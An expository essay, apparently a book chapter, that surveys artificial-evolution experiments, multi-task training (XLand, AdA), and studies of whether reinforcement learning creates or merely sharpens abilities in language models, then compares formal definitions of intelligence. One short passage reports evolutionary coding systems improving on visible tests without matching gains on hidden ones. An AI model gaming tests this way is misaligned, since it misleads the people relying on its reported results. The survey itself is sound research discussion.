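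Lenski and colleagues anticipated the objection that they had rigged the experiment by rewarding intermediate steps, and replied that evolutionary theory requires such steps. That is a good answer to doubts about whether complex features can evolve. For general intelligence, though, the main doubt is whether a suitable series of rewarded steps exists, and in Avida people designed one. The organisms also learned nothing during their lives.

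### Evolving a learning algorithm

A good learner is a more relevant target than a logic function. Real, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *AutoML-Zero*, tried to evolve learning algorithms out of basic mathematics. Each candidate program had three parts, which set up its memory, made predictions, and updated the memory after seeing the right answer. All three started empty. To fill them, the search could draw on 65 operations at about high-school level, such as multiplying a vector by a number, but not on derivatives or ready-made machine-learning components. In each cycle, it took a few programs at random, copied the best of them with a random change, and deleted the oldest program in the population.

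Good programs are rare in such a large space. Even on the easy problem of fitting a linear relationship, only about one random program in ten million beat a standard hand-written method. Evolution found such programs five times as efficiently as random guessing, and its advantage grew on harder problems.

One experiment clearly shows that varied tasks can favour a general procedure over a stored answer. Real and colleagues generated the data for each task with a small neural network that had random weights. When there was only one task, the evolved program contained that network's weights as constants. When there were 100 tasks, each with different weights, the program learned the weights by backpropagation, the standard way of calculating gradients in a neural network. A count of bits would suggest this result, because a learning procedure takes fewer bits to write down than 100 sets of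 weights. But the team had made this search easier by fixing the length of the programs and allowing only the operations that such networks need.

A harder test without these restrictions required programs to tell two kinds of object apart in tiny photographs. In 13 of 20 runs, the evolved program beat a simple hand-designed neural network on pairs of objects the search had not used.

| Method | Accuracy on the final test images |
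|---|---|
| Logistic regression, a simple standard method | 77.65% |
| Hand-designed two-layer network | 82.22% |
| Best evolved program | 84.06% |

The evolved program also did better on three other image datasets. Its evolved techniques included several that people already use, such as adding noise to the inputs and combining weights from different stages of training.

The experiment by Real and colleagues is probably the best evidence so far that selection can build a learner from simple parts. But the learner only sorts images into two classes, and it beat a basic network by less than two percentage points. At the reported speeds, the search must have gone through something like ten trillion programs to find it. The programs had no loops, so evolution could hardly have found a deep network. They also had no way to express convolution, which applies one filter across a whole image. Real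 and colleagues had to untangle some of the evolved code by hand before they could tune it for new tasks.

### Evolving the tasks as well

People chose the tasks in both of those experiments. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (2019) introduced an algorithm that evolves tasks and solutions together. The tasks are obstacle courses with stumps, gaps, stairs and rough ground, and the solutions are small neural networks that control a simulated two-legged walker. A run starts with one walker on flat ground and then repeats three steps:

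1. POET randomly alters courses that a walker can already handle. It keeps the most unusual new courses that are neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers.
2. It trains each walker on its own course with an evolution strategy, a method that scores many randomly altered copies of a network and moves the weights towards the alterations that did well.
3. It tries walkers on one another's courses, and replaces any walker that a visitor outperforms.

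The last step can help a walker that is stuck with a poor gait. In one run, the walker on flat ground had learned to shuffle along on its knees. A copy moved to a course with stumps, where it eventually had to stand up and jump. When this descendant returned to the flat course, it became a better walker than the original, scoring 349, while further training of the kneeling walker gave only 309.

Training directly on POET's harder courses failed. A walker needed 230 points to pass, and on five of these courses the best scores from direct training were between about 14 and 40. The walkers had learned to stop in front of obstacles, because they lost 100 points if they fell. Training on gradually harder versions of the target course also failed on the most difficult courses, even with as much computation as POET had used. The useful intermediate tasks were not simply easier versions of the final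 one, so a designer would have struggled to choose them in advance.

POET thus generated its own series of increasingly hard problems, which Avida could not do, but the walkers it produced were still narrow. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2020), in *Enhanced POET*, scored walkers on 80 courses from a single run and found that they tended to specialise in particular kinds of terrain. The growing set of problems had not produced a single walker that could handle all of them.

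### Why the runs stall

Natural evolution has kept producing new kinds of organism for billions of years, but artificial evolution usually stops doing so much sooner. *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* (2025) notes that most artificial evolution systems reach a plateau in complexity.

Wang and colleagues counted the new courses that POET eventually solved. The count levelled off after about 20,000 iterations, and the cause is fairly clear, since a handful of numbers described every course and few new kinds were left. In their improved version, a small evolving network generates the ground, which can take any shape. They also changed the test of novelty, so a course now counts as new if the walkers rank differently on it than on earlier courses. A walker that keeps one leg raised, for example, does badly on flat ground but well among stumps. With these changes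 the count was still rising at 60,000 iterations, though somewhat more slowly after 30,000. Wang and colleagues expect it to flatten eventually, because a walker can physically cross only so many kinds of terrain.

Using a fitness score may also limit what artificial evolution can produce. Zare (2026), in *Cultivating Machine Intelligence*, argues that evolution produced intelligence without any designed objective, and proposes growing AI in a simulated ecology where programs compete for energy. The proposal is theoretical and has no results. Sharma (2026), in *Genesis*, ran evolution without an overall fitness score. Agents survived if they stayed within physical limits and compared well with others on energy use, resources and stability of interactions. In 7 of 12 runs, evolution stayed active after the score was removed, meaning that a good share of genetic changes lasted more than 500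 generations. But the agents' complexity levelled off in all seven, so removing the score was not enough to sustain innovation, at least in this small world.

Sharma then let agents change their surroundings by releasing a chemical, since living things reshape their environments. A control group incurred the same penalty for releasing the chemical, but it had no effect on their world. After 50,000 generations, neither group's behaviour was more complex than the other's. This is weak evidence about nature, because the measured complexity of the agents' traits was zero in both groups, which suggests that the agents were too simple to make use of the ability to change their surroundings.

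Scale may also matter. Sharma's populations had 512 members and Avida's had 3,600, whereas Cotra assumed that about 10<sup>21</sup> animals were alive at any time. Narrow results from such small runs are therefore only weak evidence that selection cannot produce generality. But more computation alone would not have helped the original POET, because its world had run out of new problems.

Some researchers now bring in novelty from outside the simulation. In *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* (2025), a model that understands images and text proposes each new target for a simulated life form. This raised a measure of visual novelty by an average of 0.009, a small but detectable gain. *TerraLingua* (2026) goes further by filling its world with language-model agents that have no preset goals. Both approaches may keep a run interesting for longer, but they give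 up starting from scratch, which is what made the earlier experiments informative.

### Clune's proposal

Jeff Clune, one of POET's creators, thinks algorithms like these could eventually produce general AI, by which he means AI at least about as smart as humans. *AI-GAs* (Clune, 2019) contrasts two routes to it. On the manual route, researchers discover the building blocks of intelligence one by one and then work out how to combine them. On the other, they write an AI-generating algorithm, which must automatically design the structure of networks, devise the learning algorithms, and create the environments in which to learn. Clune considers creating the environments the hardest of these tasks.

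Clune favours automating the design of learning systems, partly because of what happened in computer vision. Researchers there spent decades designing features such as edge detectors by hand, until networks that learned their own features overtook hand-designed ones around 2012. Clune expects learned designs to replace hand-designed learning systems in the same way. Clune also uses the evolutionary argument to conclude that automation is "the only approach that we are certain can work". The doubts about luck and computation apply to this argument too. Clune thought automation was more likely to succeed first, but with high uncertainty.

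AutoML-Zero and POET each cover part of this programme. AutoML-Zero evolved learning algorithms for human-supplied tasks, while POET evolved tasks for walkers that used a human-supplied learning method. The success of language models has so far favoured the manual route, as well as Byrnes's view of AI development. But Clune's emphasis on rich learning environments is better supported, because human text gives language models an enormous variety of problems to learn from, which is much of what the third part of the programme was meant to provide.

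### Language models as a source of variants

A random change to a working program usually breaks it. A language model can instead read the program and suggest a sensible change. Google DeepMind (2025) used this idea in AlphaEvolve, which improves programs with the company's Gemini models. A user supplies a starting program and a way to score it. AlphaEvolve shows some of the better-scoring programs to the language model, which writes new versions. Automatic evaluators run and score these, and the cycle repeats without changing the language model's weights.

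In mathematics, the evolved program is often a search method rather than the answer itself. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that this saves computation, because the language model only has to design a good search, which ordinary computers can then run many times with far less computation. AlphaEvolve has also had many practical uses. According to Digital Today, Google DeepMind's results after one year included 30% fewer errors in detecting DNA variants. The payment company Klarna doubled the training speed of its large models, and the software company Schrödinger made some of its molecular models about four times faster.

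Other groups have reproduced the approach. The open-source system *CodeEvolve* (2025) matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) applied a similar method to the problem of how many ones a grid of zeros and ones can hold without containing a forbidden pattern. The paper attributes the method's power to the coding and reasoning abilities that language models already have.

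How much does selection add to those abilities? Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, examined 121 runs of four such systems on problems from mathematics and programming contests. Several of their findings suggest that cumulative selection does less than the name implies:

- The best program was typically only six edits away from the starting program in mathematics, and four in the programming contests. In Avida, EQU took between 51 and 721 steps. A language model can rewrite a whole program in one edit, so each step does far more of the work.
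- About 30% of the lines that the models added were exact copies of lines that the same lineage had deleted earlier.
- On the mathematical problems, the researchers took programs from the middle of a run and merely tuned their numerical constants, using 24 trials each. This matched or beat the run's final result for 13 of 15 programs.
- When they repeated the prompts behind 36 breakthroughs, the models almost never wrote the same program again, but the new programs typically reached about three-quarters of the original score.

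Selection still contributes something, since those prompts contained programs that earlier rounds had kept. Structural changes to a program also improved the score more often than most edits did, although the models did more tuning. The runs lasted only 100 iterations and did not include AlphaEvolve, so longer searches may depend more on selection. Even so, much of the ability evidently comes from the model.

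Selection on a narrow score can also lead to overfitting. In the programming contests, two of the four systems improved on the visible tests without a matching gain on the hidden ones for at least 30% of the problems.

### Evolving agents and weights

The same loop can work on an AI agent instead of a separate program. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Clune and colleagues introduced in 2025, a coding agent rewrites its own code, including the tools and procedures it uses. The system tests the new versions on programming tasks and keeps an archive of them, so later versions can branch off from earlier ones that were not the best at the time. The agents became considerably better at programming, but the language model inside them stayed the same, so the process evolved a better way of using a general system.

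Evolution strategies, which POET used to train its walkers, change the weights themselves. Suppose that θ stands for the weights and E for the score. The method makes n copies of the network, adds random noise σε<sub>i</sub> to the weights of each, and estimates the slope of the score as

(1/nσ) × Σ E(θ + σε<sub>i</sub>) ε<sub>i</sub>

Suppose there is a single weight and two copies, one with the weight 0.1 higher and one with it 0.1 lower. If the higher copy scores 10 and the lower scores 6, the slope is (10 − 6) / 0.2 = 20, so the weight should go up. The method needs only each copy's total score, so it is useful when engineers cannot calculate a gradient.

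POET used 512 copies for each step, on networks with fewer than 3,000 weights. Researchers have since used evolution strategies to fine-tune language models with billions of weights. This is surprising, because random changes to so many weights should mostly be noise. It may work because a trained model is already close to many good solutions, which would make even a rough estimate of the slope useful. Gradient descent had already given these models their breadth, so the experiments show that selection can adjust a general system, which is much easier than creating one.

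### Evolutionary search on ARC puzzles

The ARC puzzles are a natural test for evolved programs because each has its own hidden rule, which a solver must work out from a few example pairs of coloured grids. These pairs can also be used to score a program before it attempts the test grid.

Berman's *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again* describes a solver that evolves instructions in plain English. The language model Grok-4 writes 30 candidate instructions for a puzzle. If none works for all the examples, the model revises the best five separately, then combines the five highest scorers to write five more. The solver therefore makes at most 40 attempts, with only two rounds of selection after the first batch. Another system, SOAR, also trains its language model on records of its own searches so that the model becomes better at proposing programs. According to ARC Prize (2025), the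 organisation that runs the contest, SOAR scored up to 52% on the first version of ARC-AGI.

Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) report in *ARC Prize 2025* that a similar loop of proposals and corrections raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on the harder ARC-AGI-2 puzzles from 31% to 54%, while the cost per puzzle rose from $0.81 to $31. They add that such loops work only where the underlying model already knows enough about the subject.

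Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes AlexNot, a 2026 system that uses evolutionary search to look for short programs that explain a puzzle's example grids. It uses no language model or other neural network. AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at about $0.000035 each. The winner of the 2025 contest, a neural system, scored 24% at $0.20 per puzzle, but on a private set, so the two scores are not directly comparable. The two systems combined reached 31.53% on the contest leaderboard, which suggests that they solve partly different puzzles.

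AlexNot comes closer to starting from scratch than the other ARC solvers, but hand-written pattern-matchers guide its search towards basic concepts such as movement and counting. The designers of ARC built the puzzles from the same kind of concepts, so people had already fitted the search to the test. The result would be much stronger evidence that selection can create generality if evolution had also produced those concepts.

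## Experiments with neural networks trained on many tasks

Artificial evolution from scratch has so far produced only narrow abilities. Gradient descent and reinforcement learning have produced broader ones, including the ability to learn tasks absent from training. The variety of the training tasks seems to matter a great deal. Researchers can test this directly in small networks, because they know everything those networks were trained on.

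### In-context learning

OpenAI trained GPT-3, a language model from 2020, only to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. The model could nevertheless learn a task from examples in its input. If the input paired "sea" with "mer" and "dog" with "chien", and then gave "house", the model would usually continue with "maison". OpenAI's researchers tested it with no examples, one example and several. Examples usually helped, and they helped larger models more.

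Nobody programmed GPT-3 with a procedure for learning from examples. It plausibly acquired one because such a procedure improves prediction. Text is full of lists, tables and repeated patterns, and a network that can work out the pattern from the first few entries will predict the later ones better. Gradient descent therefore strengthens the parts of the network that do this, even though the training score measures only prediction.

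Erden calls "learning" a misnomer here because nothing in the system changes permanently. That is partly a dispute about words, and it matters more whether the model works out a new task or only recognises one from its training. The internet contains many French word lists, so the model could be doing either in the translation example.

Outsiders can test what the largest models do, but they usually cannot find out which part of the training caused it. Developers rarely disclose their training data, so nobody else can check whether it included a test task. Outsiders also cannot retrain the model without a certain kind of text to see which abilities disappear.

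### The task-diversity threshold

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, avoided this problem by using artificial tasks. Each task is a hidden list w of eight numbers. The network sees up to 16 examples, each with eight random inputs x and an output

y = w · x + noise

and has to predict each output before seeing it. Raventós and colleagues drew a fixed set of tasks, trained a small transformer on those alone, and then tested it on newly drawn tasks. They repeated this with different numbers of training tasks, up to about a million.

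The advantage of this design is that mathematics gives the best possible strategy for each situation. If only the training tasks ever occur, the best strategy is recall, which compares the examples with every training task and averages the tasks, giving by far the most weight to those that fit best. If any task can occur, the best strategy is a standard statistical method called ridge regression:

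ŵ = (X<sup>T</sup>X + σ²I)<sup>−1</sup> X<sup>T</sup>y

Here X contains the inputs seen so far, y contains the outputs, σ² is the noise variance (0.25 in the experiment) and I is the identity matrix. The formula does not use the training tasks.

The two strategies can give very different answers. Suppose each task is to multiply the input by a fixed number, which was 1 or 3 in the training tasks and is 5 in the new task. The examples are an input of 1 with an output of 5, and an input of 2 with an output of 10. Recall gives 3, the nearest stored number, while ridge regression gives 25/5.25, or about 4.8.

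With up to about 64 training tasks, the network behaved as if it were recalling those tasks, and it did badly on new ones. With more, it began to do better on new tasks than recall would. The effect of training on more examples of the same tasks changed somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Below that threshold, the extra examples pushed the network towards recall, while above it they brought the network closer to ridge regression, and it solved new tasks about as well as the best possible method.

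Because the network, the training method and the total number of examples stayed the same, the variety of tasks must have caused the difference. The network had plenty of opportunity to memorise the tasks, because even when there were 32,768 of them, each one appeared about 3,900 times during training.

Above the threshold, recall would still have scored slightly better on the training tasks, so the training score alone cannot explain why the network became more general. Something else in the network or the training process must favour the general method. This fits the bit-counting argument that a general procedure becomes more compact than stored answers when there are many tasks. The argument also fits the findings that a penalty on large weights lowered the threshold and that a smaller network, with less room for stored answers, switched to the general method at between 2,048 and 4,096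 tasks.

The threshold also grew slowly as the tasks became more complex. It roughly doubled each time Raventós and colleagues doubled the length of the hidden list, from 8 numbers to 16 and then 32. The number of tasks needed to cover all the possibilities grows exponentially with that length, so the network needed only a tiny sample of those tasks.

However, every new task in this experiment was another linear equation. The network learned a general method for one kind of problem, which is far short of general intelligence. It is also unclear how to count the tasks in a collection of text, so the threshold cannot be used to make a prediction about language models.

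### XLand

Agents that learn by acting in a simulated world can face more varied tasks, and they avoid the objection that their generality comes from human text. Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, trained such agents at DeepMind in XLand, a 3D world of ramps, platforms and coloured objects. Goals combine simple relations such as "near", "on", "holding" and "seeing", so an agent might have to hold a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one. Each agent receives a first-person view and its own goal, but not the goals of the one or two other players.

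The training combined three of the processes that count as selection-like optimisation, at different speeds:

- Reinforcement learning adjusted each agent's weights from second to second.
- Over hours, a program chose tasks on which the agent did better than random actions but had not yet succeeded fully. The settings of this program evolved too, because better agents in a population replaced worse ones and passed on slightly altered settings.
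- Over days, each new generation of agents began by imitating the best agent of the previous one. There were five generations.

The final agent had trained on about 700,000 different games. Stooke and colleagues tested it on 11,746 new tasks, made by combining 1,678 pairs of games and worlds with seven kinds of other player. It earned some reward in 95% of them. The rest turned out to be impossible for a human too, usually because they required making an uncooperative opponent do something. Earning some reward is a low bar, though, since a single moment of success in a two-minute game was enough.

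Forty-two tasks written by hand were more demanding, and some could not have come up in training. They included versions of Capture the Flag and Hide and Seek. On average, the agent achieved its goal for 585 of the 900 time steps in a game, which is at least 65% of what a perfect player could achieve.

In one of these tasks, the agent had to reach an object on a high platform with no ramp, a situation that the training worlds excluded. It threw objects around until a flat slab landed propped against the platform, used a gadget to freeze the slab in place, and walked up it. This could be tool use, but Stooke and colleagues note that throwing things may just be what the agent does when nothing else works. In another task, a game like rock, paper, scissors, the agent never deliberately picked up the sphere that would have beaten its opponent's.

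People contributed a lot to this result by designing the language of goals and building a network with special machinery for goals that offer several options. Replacing that machinery with a simpler design cut performance by about 30%. Also removing the automatic choice of tasks cut the remaining performance by about 65%, so besides having a vast number of tasks available, the agent needed them in a useful order, as POET's walkers did.

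### AdA

The XLand agent was given the rules of its world. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team (2023) hid some of the rules from its agent, AdA. Bringing two objects together might turn them into the object AdA needs, or make both disappear. AdA gets several short trials at each task. The world resets after every trial, but AdA keeps its memory, so it can experiment first and use the results later. Its weights do not change during the trials, so this is in-context learning from trial and error.

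AdA trained on a pool of 25 billion tasks and was tested on 1,000 others. Its score rose with more trials on over 80% of the test tasks. In one task, it tried different combinations of objects until it found the right pair, then went straight to that pair in later trials.

On 30 further tasks that the team wrote by hand, AdA improved from trial to trial about as quickly as human players did. Comparing their absolute scores is less reliable because the human players reported lag. AdA solved some tasks that the humans could not, probably because those tasks required very precise control. Humans solved a few that AdA could not, including one that required using one object as a tool to move another, which hardly ever happened in training.

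This failure and a comparison of two training task pools both suggest that AdA's generality depends heavily on what its training covered. Agents trained on 25 billion tasks did better on new tasks than agents of the same size trained on 200 million, especially on the tasks they found hardest, and the advantage was greater for larger networks. As in the regression experiment, the researchers set the variety of tasks themselves, so this is evidence of causation, not just correlation. But both pools contained the same kinds of task, and nearly all the test tasks came from the same generator.

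AdA is also a weaker example than GPT-3 of an ability that nobody trained for. Its designers gave it repeated trials at the same task, so learning from early trials earned more reward. They did not specify how to explore or what to remember, and AdA learned both through training. A standard recurrent network, which compresses its whole past into a single running summary, failed to adapt, while networks that could look back at individual moments succeeded.

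### A discovered learning rule

AdA's training used a reinforcement learning rule written by people. Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind automated the design of such rules in *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*, published in *Nature* in 2025. In their system, a second network determines how each agent changes its behaviour after new experience. A population of agents learns in many environments under this rule, and an outer process adjusts the second network so that agents trained by it earn more reward.

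The resulting rule also worked in environments not used to discover it, where it was competitive with rules designed by experts. This is a much stronger result than AutoML-Zero's image classifiers, and it is some evidence against Byrnes's expectation that people would write the learning algorithms. But people still wrote the outer process and designed the agents' networks. The search also used gradients, so the result does not show that blind mutation could have found the same rule.

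### Does reinforcement learning create abilities or select them?

An agent that starts with random weights cannot do anything useful, so any skill it has after reinforcement learning must have come from that training. The source is less clear for language models, which have already learned a great deal from text when developers train them by reinforcement learning, as they now do, on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. This training might create new abilities, or it might only make the model use its existing ones more often.

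*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem and measuring pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. A single attempt measures reliability, while hundreds of attempts show which problems the model can solve at all.

Suppose reinforcement learning raises a model's success rate on one problem from 30% to 90% but lowers it on another from 2% to zero. The model's average success rate on a single attempt rises from 16% to 45%, but it can now solve fewer problems. With 256 attempts at each, the original model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model would solve only the first.

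Yue and colleagues found this pattern in several model families, on mathematics, programming and problems involving images. The table shows how one model with seven billion weights scored on mathematics problems it had not trained on.

| Training steps | Solved with one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

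Training reduced the range of problems the model solved, but this loss was much smaller than the gain in reliability. On a set of 30 competition problems, the original model solved 23 at least once, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

A model given hundreds of attempts can get an answer right by guessing. The answers to those competition problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind the rarest successes. They judged that the original model had reasoned correctly at least once in five of the six clear cases from the competition problems. They may have been too generous, because one of the two solutions they print as examples of correct reasoning gets two sums wrong by 100 each, and the errors cancel out. The programming results showed the same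 pattern and are more convincing, because a program is unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

The way these models learn helps to explain it. In a common method called GRPO, the model makes several attempts at a problem, and each attempt with reward r receives the score

A = (r − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Training makes attempts with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. If two of eight attempts succeed, each success scores about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all eight fail, they all score the same and the model learns nothing from them. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has less than a 1% chance of solving it at least once in eight, so training will usually miss that ability, and may accidentally weaken it while strengthening others.

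Natural selection also works only on variants that have already appeared, but it can accumulate them into something new. Reinforcement learning could do the same if it ran for long enough on suitable problems, but whether it does is disputed.

### Longer training and newer results

Mingjie Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA reported in 2025 that prolonged reinforcement learning (ProRL) on varied tasks let a model solve some problems that the original model never solved, however many attempts it had. Liu, Diao and colleagues describe such a run in detail in *Scaling Up RL* (2025). They trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on 136,000 problems in five areas, including mathematics, programming and logic puzzles. When progress stalled, they reset the reference copy of the model that the training method uses to limit change, which allowed the model to keep improving.

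The average score rose by about 15 percentage points in mathematics, 14 in programming and 55 on logic puzzles. The last figure exaggerates the gain in reasoning, because the original model often put its answers in the wrong format and so failed even simple arithmetic. The trained model also made little progress on some harder kinds of puzzle. Liu and colleagues suggest that it lacked the necessary skills or background knowledge and might need examples to start from, which is what one would expect from the scoring formula.

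*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, October 2026) compared 20 trained models, including a later version of the ProRL model, with the original models they were trained from. It divided each change in score into three parts: finishing more answers within the length limit, getting finished answers right more often, and solving problems that the original model got wrong in all eight attempts. After subtracting problems that only the original model solved, the third part added at most 2.1 percentage points on each of four sets of physics and mathematics problems.

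Much of the apparent improvement from training was due to the length limit. On one group of problems with a tight limit, the original models scored 44% and the trained ones 68%. When Yang made the limit 16 times longer, the original models scored 80%. Training did make answers more reliable where the original models already had enough room.

Yang also examined 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, and just 3.5% held up when Yang repeated the attempts or read the solutions. This is good evidence that new abilities are rare in mathematics and physics. It does not refute ProRL, because Yang did not test the logic puzzles on which prolonged training had helped most. The models Yang started with had also already learned to reason at length, many by imitating a stronger model trained with reinforcement learning. They may therefore already have had some of what reinforcement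 learning can add.

Two smaller studies from November 2026 support the sceptics' view. *What Broke & Why* (2026) found that a trained model with 14 billion weights did better than the original model when each had up to 16 attempts, but worse when each had 64. *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested a model on diagnosing made-up faults in computer systems. The model nearly solved the benchmark after learning to imitate 1,200 correct solutions. Reinforcement learning after that brought no detectable gain on similar faults and a gain of about a third of a percentage point on unfamiliar ones, but it lasted only 60 steps, so the result is weak evidence about longer training.

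*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can create complex abilities by making simple ones more reliable. A model that gets each step of a 20-step problem right half the time would solve the whole problem about once in a million attempts, so rewarding only the final answer would teach it almost nothing. If practice on easier problems raises its accuracy to 90% per step, it will solve the long problem about 12% of the time. Someone who had tested the original model with a thousand attempts would probably conclude that training had created a new ability, although the model could already do each step half the time.

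The two sides are therefore partly describing the same change in different terms. Reliability itself matters for generality, because a person who solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, and cannot tell which attempt was right, does not usefully have that ability. Training that turns rare successes into regular ones can make a system much more capable across many tasks without adding any new step of reasoning. But the rare successes must already exist, and in language models they come mostly from text.

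All of these experiments used fairly small models, with at most 32 billion weights. They are weak evidence about the leading companies' models, which receive far more reinforcement learning. It is also unclear where the small models' "original" abilities came from, because their developers have generally not published the training text. If that text included many worked solutions, the abilities may come more from deliberate preparation than from predicting ordinary text.

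### Sudden emergence

Jason Wei and colleagues argued in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) that some abilities are absent in smaller models and appear abruptly in larger ones. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jump often comes from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose that an answer has ten digits and earns credit only if all of them are right:

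| Accuracy on each digit | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

The model gets steadily better at predicting individual digits, but when only fully correct answers count, its score stays near zero and then rises sharply. Giving credit for each correct digit makes the jump disappear. This explanation is convincing for many tests, though the model still becomes useful quite suddenly for someone who needs the whole answer to be right.

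The dispute is about how quickly abilities appear, and has little bearing on whether training can produce them without anyone intending it. A smooth score can also hide an abrupt change. Raventós and colleagues found that error on new tasks fell gradually as the number of training tasks grew, with no visible jump at the threshold where networks switched from recall to a general method. The switch became clear only when they trained the networks on more examples, and those below the threshold moved toward recall while those above it moved toward the general method.

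## Competing definitions of generality

Proposed definitions of generality often conflict, so whether AdA or GPT-3 was general depends on the definition used. AdA could learn unfamiliar tasks by trial and error, but only in one kind of simulated world. GPT-3 could attempt almost any written task, though it did many of them badly.

An imaginary system makes the definitions easier to compare. It works with text, images and sound, and can attempt almost anything a person could do at a computer. It does most tasks about as well as an average adult with no special training. It can learn from examples and feedback during a session but loses everything it learned when the session ends.

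### The Legg-Hutter measure

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, reviewed psychologists' definitions and concluded that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They turned this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> V(π, μ)

Υ is agent π's score. For each environment μ, V is the total reward the agent can expect to earn there. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it, so each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum. The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.

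There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because they regard Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, as part of intelligence. For example, most people would continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, even though the formula 2k<sup>4</sup> − 20k<sup>3</sup> + 70k<sup>2</sup> − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next.

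Here is the calculation for just three environments, with invented complexities and rewards:

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Chess computer | Simple learner | Imaginary system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternate between two buttons | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Give up a small reward now for a larger one later | 5 bits | 1/32 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Play chess | 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
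| Weighted total | | | 0.001 | 0.081 | 0.079 |

A perfect agent would score 0.157. The chess computer gets almost nothing for perfect chess, and chess would count for far less if it were assigned a realistic complexity. The imaginary system does fairly well in every environment but still scores slightly less than the simple learner, which is better at pressing buttons and hopeless at chess. The measure therefore rewards breadth, but competence in the simplest environments can outweigh much competence in more complex ones.

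The weights also depend on the programming language, or reference machine, used to describe the environments. If a different machine took 10 bits to describe the buttons and 3 to describe chess, the chess computer would score 0.125, easily the higher score. Legg and Hutter acknowledge having no elegant solution, though they expect the choice between simple machines to matter little for highly intelligent agents. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the emphasis on performance in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

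An agent's score on this measure depends partly on how fast it learns, because a slow learner misses rewards. If the button game pays 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second, and so on, an agent that works out the pattern only in time for the fourth round can earn at most 1/8 from then on. The amount of computation an agent uses doesn't affect its score. Legg and Hutter point out that nobody would call a rat with human abilities more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller.

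Each environment is a separate interaction, so forgetting reduces the imaginary system's reward only in environments that last longer than a session. The system gets a positive score, but the measure has no threshold for generality. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011) looked for a practical substitute in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. A human's score is also unknown, and Legg and Hutter suggest that it might not be especially high, since much of the brain is specialised for processing human sensory input.

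### Skill-acquisition efficiency and ARC

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argues that skill by itself is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can buy it with built-in knowledge or enormous amounts of practice. Chollet defines a system's intelligence as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking into account its prior knowledge, its experience and the difficulty of generalising. For tasks with a set pass mark, the formula is

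I = average over tasks of [ ω θ × Σ p<sub>C</sub> × GD / (P + E) ]

Here θ is the skill needed to pass a task and ω is the value that the evaluator places on passing it. The sum covers every course of training C that gets the system to that level, and p<sub>C</sub> is the probability of each. The other three terms compare lengths of programs:

- P, for priors, is the share of the information in the shortest solution that the system has at the start.
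- E, for experience, is the relevant new information that it receives in training, on the same scale.
- GD, for generalisation difficulty, is the share of the solution that is still missing from the system's initial state and the simplest program that fits its training.

Suppose three systems all pass one task, with ω and θ set to 1. A quick learner with GD = 0.6, P = 0.2 and E = 0.4 scores 0.6/0.6 = 1. A slow learner with the same GD and P needs to see the same information many times, which raises E to 2.2, so it scores 0.6/2.4 = 0.25. A system with the solution built in has nothing to generalise, so its GD is 0 and it scores 0, however skilled it is. GD, P and E rely on Kolmogorov complexity, so nobody can compute them exactly either.

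Chollet also rejects the idea that intelligence consists of finding the simplest rule that fits the data. Suppose a learner sees that −0.75 is a "no" and 0.15 is a "yes". The simplest rule is that positive numbers are "yes". If −0.1 is also a "yes", this rule fails, but a longer program that stores both examples and gives a new number the label of the nearest one succeeds. This shows that simplicity can mislead, but not that it usually does. Goldblum and colleagues found that a preference for simple solutions helped networks on many real datasets.

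Chollet defines generality as the ability to handle entirely new tasks across the whole range of human experience. A cat detector that recognises new photographs of cats falls far short of this, as does a robot that can make coffee in any kitchen. The tasks must also be new to the system's developers, who might otherwise have built in the answers.

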